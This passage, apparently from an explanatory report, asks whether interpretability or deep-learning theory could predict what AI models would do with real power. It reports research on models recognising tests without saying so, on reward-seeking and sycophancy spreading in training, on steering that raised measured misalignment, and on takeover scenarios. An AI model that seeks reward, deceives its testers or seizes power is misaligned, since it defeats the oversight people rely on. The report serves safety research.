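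A team of outsiders working inside the company is more practical. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Before a model's release, they could publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't changed. They could publish the forecast itself after the release. A figure for how often a model lies would probably help competitors much less than a training recipe would, so companies have a weaker case for redacting the figure.

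Shared methods may be a harder problem than secrecy. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model and another finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the faults. That implies a total of about 30, of which the teams have found 25. But if both used the same kind of test, there might be another 20 faults that neither could detect, and the calculation would still give 30.

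Two teams could easily share the same errors, because AI researchers read the same papers and often use the same few models as graders. Those models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Even METR accepted free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyse data, so it probably relied on Claude for part of an investigation into Claude's effects. A company could reduce the overlap by asking one team to forecast from the training data and the other from the internal signals of a partly trained model.

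No third party could score forecasts about the dangerous cases that cannot be tested. The weapons laboratories can't explode today's warheads either, but they can require both of their programs to reproduce the results of past explosions. Two AI teams could build up track records on ordinary models and then forecast how often a new one would take a real opportunity to seize power. If their forecasts were far apart, that would be a good reason not to give the model the opportunity. Agreement on a rate close to zero would be much stronger evidence if the teams had reached it from different, well-tested theories of how training produces a model's motives. At present, neither team would have such a theory.

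## Whether interpretability could supply laws of AI behaviour

A theory of how training produces a model's motives would have to refer to something inside the model, because two models can behave identically in every safe test and still differ in what they would do with real power. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks, can already find signals that go with particular behaviours, and change the behaviour by changing the signal. They have more difficulty finding a relation between signals and behaviour that they can trust in situations where nobody has checked it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) lists predicting behaviour in new situations among the field's unsolved problems.

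### What a law would need

Hooke's law for springs is modest by the standards of physics, but a law of AI behaviour that did as much would be very useful. It would have to meet five requirements:

- *Named quantities*: researchers know which internal quantities matter and how to measure them, as engineers can measure a spring's stretch and stiffness.
- *A rule*: they can calculate the behaviour from those quantities, as *F* = −*kX* gives the force.
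- *Stated limits*: they know where the rule stops working, as it does for an overstretched spring.
- *Unseen conditions*: the rule makes correct predictions in conditions that played no part in finding it.
- *Transfer*: it also works on models other than the ones in which researchers found it. They may have to measure some constants again, just as each new spring has its own stiffness.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests a demanding test of the fourth requirement, using new inputs on which the supposed mechanism should still work but easier shortcuts would fail. For instance, if researchers believe that an image model recognises cows by their shape, they should show it pictures of cows on a beach, in case it has been relying on grass in the background.

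### Features, probes and interventions

At each layer, a language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. In 2020 Chris Olah's team at OpenAI proposed that the basic units of a network are *features*, which correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that the network's weights connect features into *circuits*. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* treats these claims as the foundation of the field.

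Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3, 1, −2), and the direction for "this text is in French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The strength of the feature is the sum of the products:

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−2) × 0 = 2.6

A *probe* is a simple formula of this kind that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as French and English sentences. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about the language. But the model may never use that information, so researchers also need a causal intervention, in which they change the activation and see whether the output changes. In steering, for example, they might add twice the French direction to the activation, which gives (4.2, 2.6, −2) and raises the feature's strength to 4.6. If the model then switches to French, the direction affects its choice of language.

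### A circuit for choosing a name

Consider the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, correctly continues it with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In outline, the circuit works like this:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
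2. Other heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads pick up the remaining name, "Mary", and make it the most likely next word.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, summarised the task with a single variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name. They looked for this variable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model about 65 times larger than GPT-2 small, by swapping activations between sentences. For example, the answer to "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna threw a ball to" is the second name, Tom. If researchers copy only the position signal from this sentence into the one about Mary and John, the model should choose the second name there and answer "John".

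The swap replaces one part of the activation and leaves the rest alone:

new activation = *r* − *Pr* + *Ps*

Here *r* is the activation from the sentence about Mary, *s* is the one from the sentence about Anna, and *P* picks out the part that carries the signal. If that part is the first of two numbers, replacing it in (2, 5) with the first number of (−3, 1) gives (−3, 5). An algorithm searches for the *P* for which the most swaps produce the predicted name.

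### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar questions

Huang and colleagues then used the signal to forecast whether the model would answer an unfamiliar question correctly, a method they call counterfactual simulation. They copied the signal from the unfamiliar question into several questions the model was known to answer correctly. If the copied signal kept producing the answers the circuit implied, they forecast a correct answer to the unfamiliar question.

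They compared it with two methods that need no knowledge of the mechanism: the model's confidence in its own answer, and a probe trained on the activations at the end of the question. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones (guessing scores 0.5).

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
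|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Checking a price range, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer text | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

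Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes the researchers tried. The price task shows why knowing the mechanism is useful. On familiar prices, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The probe had probably relied on patterns that happened to accompany correct answers for dollar prices.

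The advantage was largest where the researchers knew the mechanism best. For the exam questions, which covered subjects from law to algebra, they knew only how the model handles a multiple-choice format, and the gain over confidence was small. A signal can also affect the answer without being a good predictor of errors. Some signals in early layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it later makes a mistake.

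This is the strongest evidence so far that knowledge of a mechanism can help predict behaviour outside the conditions in which researchers found it. But a change of currency is very small compared with a change from having no power to having a great deal. Huang and colleagues also deliberately kept the task the same and forecast only whether an answer was correct, which concerns capability.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

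*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to the problem of two models that behave identically in tests. The researchers trained hundreds of small models to classify strings of brackets, using examples that two rules would both classify perfectly. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, so only strings like this reveal which rule a model has learned.

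Models whose attention heads followed a nested pattern on the familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the unseen ones. The researchers could therefore make a good guess about how a model would behave on unseen strings without testing it on them, as a developer would like to do in dangerous cases.

In some experiments, however, disabling those heads did not change the behaviour. The pattern predicted the outcome without causing it, like Woodward's barometer. Such a signal can still be useful, but it could stop predicting the outcome if developers trained models to show the pattern.

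### Directions that track misalignment

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also identified directions for character traits, such as malice, flattery and a habit of inventing facts. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait and then to do the opposite, and took the difference between its average activations as the trait's direction. They then fine-tuned two open models on a range of data sets. The shift in a model's activations along a trait's direction correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait after fine-tuning.

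Directions for traits other than the one being measured also gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect a general worsening of character rather than a change in one trait. This fits the finding that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, but it makes the directions less useful for predicting which kind of misbehaviour will appear.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether such directions transfer between four families of models, with random directions of the same strength for comparison. A direction from one family could be useful in another without the reverse being true. The severity of a family's misbehaviour poorly predicted how well its direction transferred. Models that share a direction may still produce it with different parts, so *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share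 a Circuit?* (2026) compares individual attention heads in three fine-tuned copies of one model.

Changing a signal can also create a condition that testers can't easily produce otherwise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that in Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. This result is valuable because it showed that the ordinary test result of 0% was misleading. But 8% can't be taken as the rate at which the model would misbehave with real power, because the scenarios were still fictional and offered the model only what their writers had thought of.

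Researchers know little about how much they can alter a signal inside a model before the results become meaningless. Anthropic found that strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model talk about the bridge. When it tested other features more systematically in 2024, moderate steering worked without much damage to the model's abilities, but it sometimes changed biases that had no obvious connection to the feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network can predict whether steering with it will work. This could become part of a rule with stated limits, though the team presents it as preliminary.

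### When several explanations fit the same network

Explanations of a network are subject to structural uncertainty too. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when they differ. One researcher concludes that it computes |*a* − *b*|, and another that it computes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Both formulas are right in all four cases, but for *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the first gives 1 and the second −1.

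*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) looked for alternatives like these in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative circuits in real language models from three families. They were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

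The choice of experiment can also determine the result. Researchers often test whether a neuron matters by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with the value from another input. Suppose a neuron's activation always stays between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to zero might break the network, while replacing it with its value from another input does almost nothing. In one of the study's experiments, the two methods gave completely different results for the same neurons.

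This matters less for prediction if the rival circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits made of different parts carried out the same function. A forecaster could then use any of them. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, and that reasonable changes to the analysis could change the explanation. Researchers can test whether rival explanations are interchangeable by looking for inputs on which they predict different behaviour.

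### The disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x* is the activation, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of the corresponding feature and is usually zero. By mid-2024 researchers could extract millions of features from large commercial models this way, and many of the features were easy to understand.

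The method did less well on practical tasks. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using it to detect harmful requests. An ordinary probe performed almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes built from about 20 autoencoder features worked on familiar kinds but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which matter most for a law.

The dictionaries also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Two teams whose dictionaries overlapped so little would have trouble agreeing on laws stated in terms of those features.

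Interpretability tools also miss much of a model's computation. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction in 2024, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. In 2025 Anthropic traced the circuits behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Tools have improved since then, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the coverage and robustness of current methods as far short of full understanding. Forecasts of ordinary answers may be accurate despite this gap, but it is a worse problem for rare, dangerous behaviour, because the mechanism could be in the part the tools miss.

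Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous hacking information. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a good use of interpretability for forecasting, because a model with hidden knowledge can score as low on a test as one that has lost the knowledge, but is much more likely to regain the ability.

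### The turn to practical aims

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on tasks with clear results. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, pointed in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering had worked better than complicated methods.

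Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only its text will miss more of its thinking.

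One of the newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such a tool can describe thoughts the model never had. It also argues that researchers who judge every method by its score on a task keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods produce understanding.

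The criticism is fair as far as laws are concerned. A monitor can be well worth having even if nobody knows why it works, but without that knowledge nobody can tell when it will stop working. Teams that catch misbehaviour in today's models are still doing useful work, and somebody may later find a law from the cases they collect.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers mostly find out which training carries over by trying it. Kutasov and colleagues found by experiment that training on conversations about ethical dilemmas improved a model's conduct more broadly than training on imitation honeypots did. A law would let developers predict that difference from what the training had changed inside the model. For example, successful training might move a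 direction the model uses in almost every conversation, while unsuccessful training adds a response that only honeypots set off. Nobody has yet shown that this works as a general rule.

### Which requirements researchers have met

| | Named quantities | Rule | Stated limits | Unseen conditions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for modest changes | The algorithm transfers, but researchers have to locate the signal again |
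| Judging brackets | Yes | Usually right | No | Yes | Yes, between small models trained on the same task |
| Showing a bad character trait | Yes | A correlation | No | Yes, for new fine-tuning data | Uneven |
| Taking a real opportunity to seize power | Candidates only | No | No | No | Unknown |

The column for limits is the weakest, and it may be the most important for cases that cannot be tested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that people may apply explanations of a model's mechanisms more widely than the evidence supports.

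### Whether a theory from weak models would hold for strong ones

Suppose researchers filled in the whole table for today's models and used it to build a simulation meant to put a model in the same internal state that a real chance to take over would produce. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the theory's prediction that the two states match would be untested. If the theory were wrong about strong systems, the researchers could test the wrong state and get a reassuring result.

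One possible answer is that strong models use many of the same mechanisms as weak ones. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in models with only two layers and in models with 13 billion parameters. If a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and then reaches "Mr" again, these heads make "Dursley" more likely. The variable in the name task also appears in both GPT-2 small and a model 65 times larger. If the mechanisms behind a model's motives were shared as widely, a theory of them would require much less extrapolation.

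However, the evidence for shared mechanisms gets weaker as models grow. Olsson and colleagues showed by intervention what induction heads did in their smallest models, but relied mainly on correlations in the larger ones. Almost any language model also needs to copy sequences and choose names, so it isn't surprising that different models learn to do these things in similar ways. But a plan to deceive developers might draw on abilities that weak models don't have.

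Staged extrapolation would at least let researchers test the theory at each step. Before examining a larger model, they could write down which mechanisms they expect to find and what will happen when they disable each one. If the predictions kept succeeding, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that minds change too much between weak and strong systems would become less plausible. But a mechanism that responds only to a real opportunity to take over might not show up in any model in the series.

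## Whether a theory of deep learning could supply laws of AI behaviour

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a network after training. A theory of deep learning would use the training data, the network's size and the rule for adjusting it to predict what kind of network training will produce. If such a theory covered motives, developers could work out what a model would do with real power before they built it. Existing theory does not predict motives, though it predicts some other things very accurately.

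The learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues hope for would describe how training moves a network's parameters, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. They want it to start from the training rule, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and state its own limits. They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

1. *Solvable cases.* Mathematicians can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. For example, certain networks pick up the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later.
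2. *Limits.* An infinitely wide network is easier to describe than a real one, just as a gas is easier to describe if you assume infinitely many molecules.
3. *Simple empirical laws.* Some overall measurements, such as a model's average error, follow short formulas.
4. *Training settings.* Researchers can work out how some settings should change when they enlarge the network.
5. *Shared results.* Networks with different designs and data often end up alike inside.

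One of the most precise results concerns how sharply a network's error curves. Suppose the error near its lowest point is ½*hx*², where *x* is a parameter's distance from its best value and *h* is the curvature. A training step of size *η* changes *x* to (1 − *ηh*)*x*. At every step, *x* changes sign and shrinks by a tenth if *ηh* is 1.9, or changes sign and grows by a tenth if *ηh* is 2.1. It shrinks only if *h* is below 2/*η*. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature in real networks' steepest direction rises to about this value, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks. The result also assumes that each step uses all the training data, whereas language models learn from small batches.

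### Predicting the loss of a larger model

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and summarised the results in a scaling law:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
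- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and *α* determine how much loss a limited size adds, and how quickly this falls as the model grows.
- *B* and *β* do the same for a limited amount of text.

Their constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. With these, a developer can predict the result of making both the model and the text a hundred times larger, which takes about 10,000 times as much compute:

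| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Added by limited size | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| Added by limited text | 0.536 | 0.148 |
| Total | 2.580 | 1.912 |

The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 8% to 15%. The formula also shows how to allocate a budget. Even an infinitely large model trained on only 20 billion tokens couldn't get its loss below 1.690 + 0.536 = 2.226.

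In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original charts. Their constants give a loss of 1.955 for the larger model, a difference of only 0.043. The two versions differ more in the unavoidable loss, which is 1.82 in the newer one.

Nobody knows for certain why the loss follows this kind of curve. Some researchers attribute it to structure in the data, and the network's design and training method may matter too. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably calculate *α* and *β* in advance for realistic models. Developers have to measure them in small training runs.

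### Using a small network to choose a learning rate

The learning rate is the step size in training. Too small a rate wastes compute, and too large a rate makes training unstable. Finding the best value takes many attempts, which would be very expensive with a large model.

With the usual methods, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, because the same change to each weight adds up to a larger total change. Each unit in a layer adds up the signals from the units below, multiplied by adjustable weights. Suppose each signal is about 1, and one training step raises every weight by 0.001. The sum rises by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if there are 100 units below, but by 10 if there are 10,000. The larger rise could easily wipe out what the unit had learned.

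Dividing the learning rate by the width fixes this. For layers in the middle of the network and a common type of training method, the rule is:

*η* = *η*₀/*n*

Here *n* is the width and *η*₀ is a constant that developers find by experiment. If *η*₀ = 0.1 works best at a width of 100, the learning rate is 0.001 at that width and 0.00001 at a width of 10,000. The sum rises by 0.1 in both cases.

The *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, gives a rule like this for every layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it by asking which rules would let an infinitely wide network keep learning without its signals growing out of control. They found that some rules change the network's outputs during training but hardly change its internal features, while μP also changes the features, which most useful learning requires.

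In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The theory doesn't fully explain this success, because it describes infinitely wide networks and real ones are fairly narrow. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few properties of the network settle quickly as width increases.

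Simon and colleagues compare this research to using the Reynolds number, which helps even when nobody can calculate the flow in detail. Similarly, developers can use μP to work out how to train a wide network, but not to predict what it will learn.

### Whether different models end up alike

A theory would be much more useful if findings about one model also applied to others. One way to check is to compare the models' internal representations of words or pictures. Researchers can compare which items each model places close together, but they can't compare the activations directly, because two models may arrange the same information differently. If four of the ten items closest to "apple" in one model are also among the ten closest in the other, the overlap is 0.4.

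In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. One possible reason is that text and pictures describe the same world. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was high or low. Simon and colleagues note that later work found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

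Even strong convergence would be limited evidence about motives, because two people can agree about which animals resemble each other and still disagree about whether to steal.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a situation comes up once in a million tokens, and one model gives the harmless continuation a 99% chance there while another gives it 1%. The second model's loss on that token is higher by ln 99, or about 4.6, so its average loss is higher by only 0.0000046. The two versions of the scaling law disagreed by almost 10,000 times as much. A developer could not tell from any measurement of average loss which of these models was dangerous.

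The formula also includes the amount of training text, but it reflects the text's subject only through the fitted constants. When Tice, Radmard and colleagues changed a small part of their models' training text, how often the models chose misaligned actions changed greatly. Developers who knew only *N* and *D* would have expected the models to be the same.

Averages can be a poor guide even to capability. Hu and colleagues built three versions of a neural network that forecasts a model's test scores. The first used only the model's earlier scores, the second added its average loss, and the third instead added its separate losses on 256,000 tokens. The third version was the most accurate on all ten groups of tasks they reported in detail. The second was less accurate than the first on eight of the ten.

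Simon and colleagues deliberately prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case, with good reason, since the guarantees from older machine learning theory were too weak to explain how well large networks perform. Stronger guarantees of that kind wouldn't solve the safety problem either, because they typically limit a model's average error on inputs like those in training, and a real chance to take over would be a very different input.

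### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Some recent theory deals with propensities directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied traits that spread during reinforcement learning even though nobody rewards them. They showed that such traits follow the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

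Here *T* is the average level of a trait, *s* is how much of the trait an answer shows, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait become more likely. The other term is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes the agreeing answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance between these multipliers and agreement is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so agreement rises from 50% to 60%.

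In one experiment, a small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic and was rewarded only for correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person. In runs where at least half of the suggestions were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The Price equation closely matched how quickly this tendency developed.

However, calculating *ω* requires the model as it is after the training step, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. It would hold for any training method because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Forecasting a change would require a way to work out *ω* from the rewards and the training rule.

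*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters grows in a nearly straight line, so later changes can be forecast from earlier ones. Extending the line from early in training gave a model with more than 96% of the final reasoning performance, up to 2.5 times sooner. The forecast covers how well the model reasons but doesn't cover what it tends to do.

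### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research changed its priorities in 2026 from testing models to studying how training will shape future ones. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In December, its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presented a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The lead author is Teun van der Weij, and his co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more compute will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

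A simplified example shows why. Suppose each training environment has its own useful habit, which a model starts out using 1% of the time. The model also has a general strategy of seeking reward, which it starts out using one time in a million. Both succeed, and each training step multiplies the relative weight of whatever succeeded by 1.01. There are 1,000 steps in all:

- With one environment, both grow by the same factor, so the general strategy remains 10,000 times rarer.
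- With 100 environments, each habit gets only 10 steps and grows by a factor of 1.1. The general strategy benefits from all 1,000 steps and grows by a factor of about 21,000. It ends up nearly twice as common as the habit.

The example assumes that practice at seeking reward in one environment carries over completely to the others. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

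The starting rate matters a great deal. If the model in the example had started out seeking reward one time in a billion, reward seeking would still be about 500 times rarer than each habit after training in 100 environments. A developer would need an enormous number of tests to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million. Geodesic, a research group, therefore studies what a model is like just before its heavy reinforcement learning begins. In Geodesic's toy model, traits that are common at that point tend to become more common.

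Ordinary tests rarely show whether a model is seeking reward, because graders usually reward what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader rewarded. This fits the theory that training selects for reward-seeking, but the study covered only one run, and the later versions may also have been better at acting on what they had learned about the grader.

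Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that could do well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Researchers may also be using the wrong categories. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of the internal computations that influence their actions, because training strengthens or weakens those computations. A theory of how "honesty" spreads would work badly if training affects honesty about facts and honesty about mistakes separately.

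### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory approaches training through geometry. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours allow more freedom in the parameters than others. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of how this affects learning. In its simplest form, an ideal learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of:

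*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss, and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. A solution has a lower *λ* if more parameter settings near it work almost as well.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a *λ* of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a *λ* of 40. With 100 examples, *F* is about 96 for the simple solution and 224 for the complex one. With 10,000 examples, the values are about 5,092 and 4,368, so the learner would now use the complex solution. The change comes at around 2,300 examples. The theory can therefore explain why a learner might switch abruptly from one solution to another even though its data grows steadily.

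Measuring *λ* in a large network is difficult. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues tested a method on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true value can be calculated, and their estimates were close. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked *λ* while training a small two-layer language model. Changes in *λ* divided the training into stages that corresponded to changes in what the model could do. It first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed the induction heads that continue repeated sequences.

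These are good tests of whether *λ* measures something real. They don't show that anyone can predict a new stage before it begins, and the stages involved skills rather than motives. The formula describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters, while ordinary training follows a single path. Simon and colleagues see this research as another route to learning mechanics.

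### Arguments that no such theory is possible

Some sceptics point out that capable researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that very large networks are recent, that experiments on them produce results quickly, and that many more scientists now work on the problem. Major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These points reasonably answer the charge that the search is hopeless, but they don't indicate how long it will take.

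Another argument is that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but think theories of small parts can be useful before then. The success of μP supports this view.

A more serious objection for safety is that a theory of parameters may be too detailed to describe the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They expect to need all three, and say that learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology. Even if learning mechanics succeeds, researchers would still need to connect its results to motives, just as biologists can't work out which animals will be aggressive from the laws of physics alone.

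Other critics say the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, while Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The critics may be largely right about motives, since a model seems to learn the characters it can play from its training text.

Finally, some people expect AI to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that to oversee AI, people will need a theory they can understand. The second point would hold even if AI made the breakthroughs alone. A theory of AI motives written by an AI would need especially careful checking, because a system with bad motives would have a reason to write a false one.

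### What theory can predict before training

| Quantity | Can developers predict it before the full training run? | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a larger model trained in the same way | Yes, usually closely | Constants fitted to small runs |
| Best learning rate for a wider network | Yes, approximately | The best rate for a narrow network |
| *α* and *β* for a new kind of data | Not reliably | A better theory of data |
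| Score on a particular task | Sometimes | Small models that already show a trend |
| Whether reinforcement learning will spread a known trait | Sometimes | The trait's starting rate and its relation to reward |
| How far the trait will spread | Not reliably | A way to calculate *ω* in advance |
| Whether a model would take a real opportunity to seize power | No | A theory of motives, and a way to check it |

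Theory could probably help safety soonest with the rows about traits. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on 10 kinds of task and the other on 1,000. Before training, theorists would predict how much more often the second copy will side with its grader in a test like Højmark and colleagues'. If they got the number right for several pairs of models, their theory would be much closer to a law about motives than a scaling law for loss is. It would still cover only motives that show up when a model has little power.

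## Natural analogues, safety cases and the standard of proof

Companies may have to decide whether to build and release very powerful models before anyone has a theory that predicts what those models would do with real power. Nuclear waste regulators also have to decide without certainty, because a repository has to work for about three times as long as our species has existed. They ask for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

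### How regulators judge a million-year prediction

A repository's safety case draws on several kinds of evidence. Engineers measure how fast containers corrode, geologists study how water moves through the rock, and modellers use their results to calculate how much radioactivity could reach people. Designers also put several barriers between the waste and the surface, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.

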